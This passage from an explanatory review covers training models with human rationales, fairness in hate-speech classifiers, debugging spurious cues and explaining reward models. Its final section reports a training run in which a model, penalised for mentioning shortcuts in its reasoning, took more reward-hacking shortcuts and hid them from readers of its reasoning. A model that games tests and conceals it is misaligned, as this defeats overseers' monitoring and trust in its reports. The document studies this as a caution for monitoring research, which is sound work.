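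The versions that used a trained component to produce the attribution scores had the worst results. Joshi and colleagues suspect this is because they had not trained those scores to be faithful. If the scores do not reflect how the model decides, there is little reason to expect that making them look more human will improve its decisions.

A developer who has only familiar data, here short film reviews, would struggle to choose a good version. Two versions scored 94.3% and 94.1% on short reviews, but 96.7% and 74.7% respectively on long ones.

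Detailed human reasons may not be necessary. Joshi and colleagues replaced the marks on individual reviews with general lists of opinion words. With one attribution method, the model trained on lists scored 95.8% on long film reviews, compared with 95.5% for individual marks. Perhaps the model had learned mainly that opinion words matter, which a list can convey with far less effort. The lists did worse on artificial sentences that test particular skills, such as coping with typing errors, where only one of the six versions trained on lists beat ordinary training.

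### Highlights that look more human

Matching people's reasons can also be a goal in itself. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) used HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 English posts, to train BERT to sort social media posts into hate speech, offensive and normal. The training penalised differences between the words people had marked and the words that received attention from one of BERT's 144 attention components, called heads.

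The table compares this penalty with plain BERT and with an earlier method that first trains BERT to predict which words people marked, then trains it to classify posts. The last three rows give roughly the chance that the classifier rates a random toxic post as more toxic than a random normal one. These rows differ in whether the posts mention a social group, such as a religious or ethnic minority.

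| Measure | Plain BERT | Predicting the marks first | Attention penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of attention with human rationales | 0.130 | 0.141 | 0.539 |
| Accuracy | 0.690 | 0.704 | 0.696 |
| Both posts mention a group | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.714 |
| Only the normal post mentions a group | 0.709 | 0.748 | 0.718 |
| Only the toxic post mentions a group | 0.757 | 0.854 | 0.835 |

The penalty made the highlights overlap with people's about four times as well but barely changed accuracy. It also made the classifier worse at telling apart toxic and harmless posts about a group. Eilertsen and colleagues conclude that their method does not compromise fairness, which fits the last two rows of the table but not the third. The earlier method improved every fairness measure while hardly changing the overlap, so in this comparison more human-looking highlights were a poor sign of fairer decisions.

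The penalty applied to only one attention head, so the other 143 could stay much the same. When the researchers deleted the highlighted words, the classifier's confidence fell by 0.417, compared with 0.447 for plain BERT. The new highlights were therefore no more necessary to the decision than the old ones. They did better on a second test, in which the highlighted words alone were enough to preserve the classifier's confidence.

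### Whose reasons the model learns

People do not all mark the same words. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, report agreement on rationales of 0.49 for HateXplain and 0.62 for a Portuguese dataset of comments about Brazilian politicians, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Most methods take a majority vote, so if only one of three annotators recognises a word as a slur, the model learns that the word doesn't matter.

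Annotators who are outvoted may share a demographic background. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, collected rationales from six demographic groups, balanced by age and ethnicity, for sentiment analysis and common-sense reasoning tasks. The groups differed systematically in the words they marked. The rationales of 16 language models agreed best with those of older annotators, white annotators or both. Larger models' rationales agreed less with people's, as in the earlier study of importance alignment.

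Muscato and colleagues tried to preserve annotators' disagreement by training a model on the full spread of their labels and marks. In English, with the attention penalty, accuracy against the majority label fell slightly, from 0.696 to 0.687, but the model's probabilities moved closer to the actual split among annotators (the distance fell from 0.180 to 0.118). A moderator could use such a model to see which posts people would disagree about.

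It is less clear that the rationales were responsible, because this version also changed the labels. In another version, Muscato and colleagues kept the majority labels and counted a word as important if any annotator had marked it. The distance was 0.124, and randomly sampled words did almost as well, at 0.131.

The random words are also a useful check on training with rationales in general, because they should do worse than human reasons if those reasons teach the model something. In English they did, with accuracy of 0.659 compared with 0.696 for majority-vote rationales. In Portuguese, accuracy was 0.904 with either. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but most experiments on human rationales cannot be interpreted without a control like this.

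### Finding a fault and repairing it

Debugging with explanations doesn't require anyone to mark up the training data. A developer reads explanations of a sample of outputs and looks for a *spurious cue*, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with it. The attribution may be misleading, so the developer then changes the cue in some inputs and runs the model again. If the model does rely on the cue, the developer can delete it from the data, add examples in which it accompanies a different answer, or penalise the model for relying on it. The developer then needs to test the repaired model on data where the cue is absent or no longer helps.

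Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) ran such a test on their classifier of posts about Christianity and atheism, which had relied on words from the message headers. They trained a second classifier after removing many of the words that would not be useful in other texts, then tested both classifiers on web pages about the two subjects.

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on web pages |
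|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A developer who looked only at accuracy on the newsgroup posts would have kept the worse classifier. In another experiment, non-experts in machine learning, recruited online, read LIME explanations and marked words for deletion. Over three rounds, the retrained classifiers did better on the web pages. However, the experiment had no comparison group that marked words without explanations, so a plain list of the classifier's vocabulary might have produced some of the improvement.

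The same paper shows that explanations can help people notice a fault. The researchers deliberately trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This fault was easy to recognise once the explanations highlighted the snow.

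Faults in a chatbot may be harder to see. Qwen3-8B always chose *Phineas and Ferb* because of the show's place on the list, but the model's own explanation would have misled a developer. To fix this, a developer could train the model on shuffled lists, then repeat the 30 runs to see whether the preference had gone.

### Worked explanations in the prompt

Developers can also influence a model without retraining it by putting a few solved examples in the prompt, and they can add an explanation of why each answer is correct. The effect lasts only as long as the examples stay in the prompt.

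*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, August 2026) compared explanations from different sources, using GPT-4o mini, two Llama models and a Mistral model. Each prompt included six examples, all questions that the model had previously got wrong. The table shows the average accuracy of the four models, in per cent. In the last column, the models had no examples but were told to reason step by step.

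| Task | Examples only | With human explanations | With the model's own | With GPT-4o mini's | With o3-mini's | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 79.1 | 77.3 | 75.3 | 79.9 | 78.0 | 75.6 |
| Sentence pairs | 72.4 | 72.6 | 71.1 | 70.1 | 60.8 | 59.1 |
| Sarcasm | 58.7 | – | 55.6 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 75.2 |
| True-or-false logic | 67.1 | – | 87.7 | 90.0 | 91.6 | 80.6 |
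| Judging causes | 61.9 | – | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.4 | 64.8 |
| School mathematics | 72.4 | – | 69.0 | 76.8 | 76.5 | 80.9 |

Human-written explanations, available for two tasks, lowered accuracy by about two points on one and made practically no difference on the other. The large gains came from model-written explanations on sarcasm and logic, where telling the models to reason step by step also helped a lot. Part of the benefit may therefore come from prompting the model to write out its reasoning, regardless of the reasons given in the examples.

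The content of the explanations still mattered. When Dhaini and colleagues shuffled GPT-4o mini's explanations among the examples for a task, accuracy was 10 points lower on average than with a selected set of correctly matched explanations. Shuffling o3-mini's explanations lowered accuracy by about 6 points. Shuffling human explanations lowered it by almost 11 points on sentence pairs but not at all on common sense.

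Dhaini and colleagues tested whether models learn more from faithful explanations. They scored the models' own explanations with two automated measures of faithfulness and built prompts from the highest-scoring ones. These prompts raised accuracy by about one point compared with randomly selected explanations. The lowest-scoring explanations lowered accuracy by about four points on both measures. On the second measure, the whole drop came from mathematics, where accuracy fell by 38 points, while accuracy on the other five tasks was almost three points higher than with random explanations. The two measures also disagreed about roughly half of the explanations.

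Unusually, the researchers had told the models the correct answers before asking for these explanations. An explanation of why the correct answer is right cannot faithfully describe how a model reached a wrong one, but it may be no less useful for improving accuracy. In a separate comparison, explanations of the correct answers helped more on average than the models' original explanations of their mistakes.

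### Explaining the model that gives the rewards

Much of a chatbot's behaviour comes from training in which another model, the *reward model*, scores its answers. The chatbot learns to write answers that score highly, so a fault in the reward model can cause a recurring fault in the chatbot's answers. Because a reward model returns a number, researchers can apply LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals to it as easily as to a classifier.

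Suppose a reward model gives an answer a score of 0.62. Adding a paragraph of padding raises the score to 0.71, while correcting a factual error raises it only to 0.64. These counterfactuals suggest that a chatbot trained with this reward model will learn to pad its answers before it learns to check its facts. The developer could add training examples in which people prefer the shorter answer and retrain the reward model. Alternatively, the developer could use a reward model that gives separate scores for human-readable features, such as accuracy, politeness and length, then see how much each one counts and change its weight.

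Neither step shows that the chatbot has improved, because the corrected reward model might, for instance, have stopped favouring padding and started favouring bullet points. To find out, the developer would have to train one copy of the chatbot with the old reward model and another with the corrected one, then compare their answers. It is unclear whether anyone has used an explanation to correct a reward model and then made this comparison.

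### What would count as evidence about values

To test whether explanations bring a model closer to human values, researchers would first have to specify which values, and whose. They would then train copies of the model with the explanations, without them, and with shuffled explanations, keeping everything else the same. Finally, they would put each copy in new situations and ask people who had not written the explanations to judge its behaviour.

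Changing what a model says about its reasons would not be enough to change its behaviour. For example, training GPT-5.2 to state its principle in the self-driving car dilemma more clearly would not have made it follow that principle.

*LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026) shows that a language model can repeat another model's reasons while mostly keeping its own predictions. The researchers gave a language model medical records and asked for a prediction. In some prompts, they included SHAP scores from another model trained on such records. With these scores, the overlap between the features that the two models treated as important rose from 0.145 to 0.658, and the models agreed almost perfectly on whether each feature raised or lowered the risk. Yet the language model's accuracy improved by only three percentage points.

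Solved examples, by contrast, hardly changed which features the model treated as important, with the overlap rising only to 0.204, but they raised its F1 score from zero to 0.596. With both the examples and the SHAP scores, the overlap reached 0.741 and accuracy reached 75.3%. Measuring only the stated reasons would have made the SHAP scores look successful while missing the benefit of the examples.

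The hate speech experiments come closer to the standard, because equal treatment of social groups is a value and the researchers measured the classifiers' behaviour. The results depended on the training method, and one of the three fairness measures got worse under the attention penalty. These classifiers only label posts, so the results are weak evidence of how a chatbot would treat its users.

*Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (October 2026) covers human judgement more broadly, drawing on 4.70 million judgements. The researchers estimated statistically which property had driven each choice, and a language model put this into words. They then trained a small image-and-text model on these explanations. It was 56.8% accurate, compared with 53.4% for a baseline that reasoned step by step. When a different model wrote the explanations, accuracy was 56.5%.

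This is evidence about conduct, and the reasons came from what people chose rather than from what they said about their choices. But the explanations included the choices as well as the reasons, so the reasons may not account for all of the gain. The judgements also concern what people think things mean, which is different from what they think is right, so a model could group objects exactly as people do and still help someone commit fraud.

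### Training explanations to look good

If developers reward a model for explanations that people like, the model may learn to write better explanations without behaving better. It may even learn to leave out what people would object to. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to earn a high score without doing the task as intended, such as exploiting a flaw in the test.

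Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61% during training. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

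Someone reading the model's reasoning to find shortcuts would have missed about 11% of them at the start and 36% at the end. If shortcuts increased as much as the signs of them did, the number that the reasoning didn't mention roughly quadrupled. Someone who counted only the suspicious words would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest.

The run was small, and no Google product came from it. But Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them in the first. Dragan and Popa give the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

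Such pressure does not always backfire. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that rewarding a model partly on its written reasoning could produce more capable and better aligned agents if the training pressure was low. The effect also depends on what is rewarded. Admoni and colleagues rewarded explanations for relying on the same words as the answer, rather than for pleasing a reader, and accuracy did not suffer. This method improves the model's explanations of its answers but leaves the answers largely unchanged.

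Training on human ratings of explanations is riskier, because the ratings measure plausibility. It makes explanations less useful as a warning, so the developer needs another way to check the model's behaviour. Google could tell that shortcuts had become more common only because it also examined the solutions.
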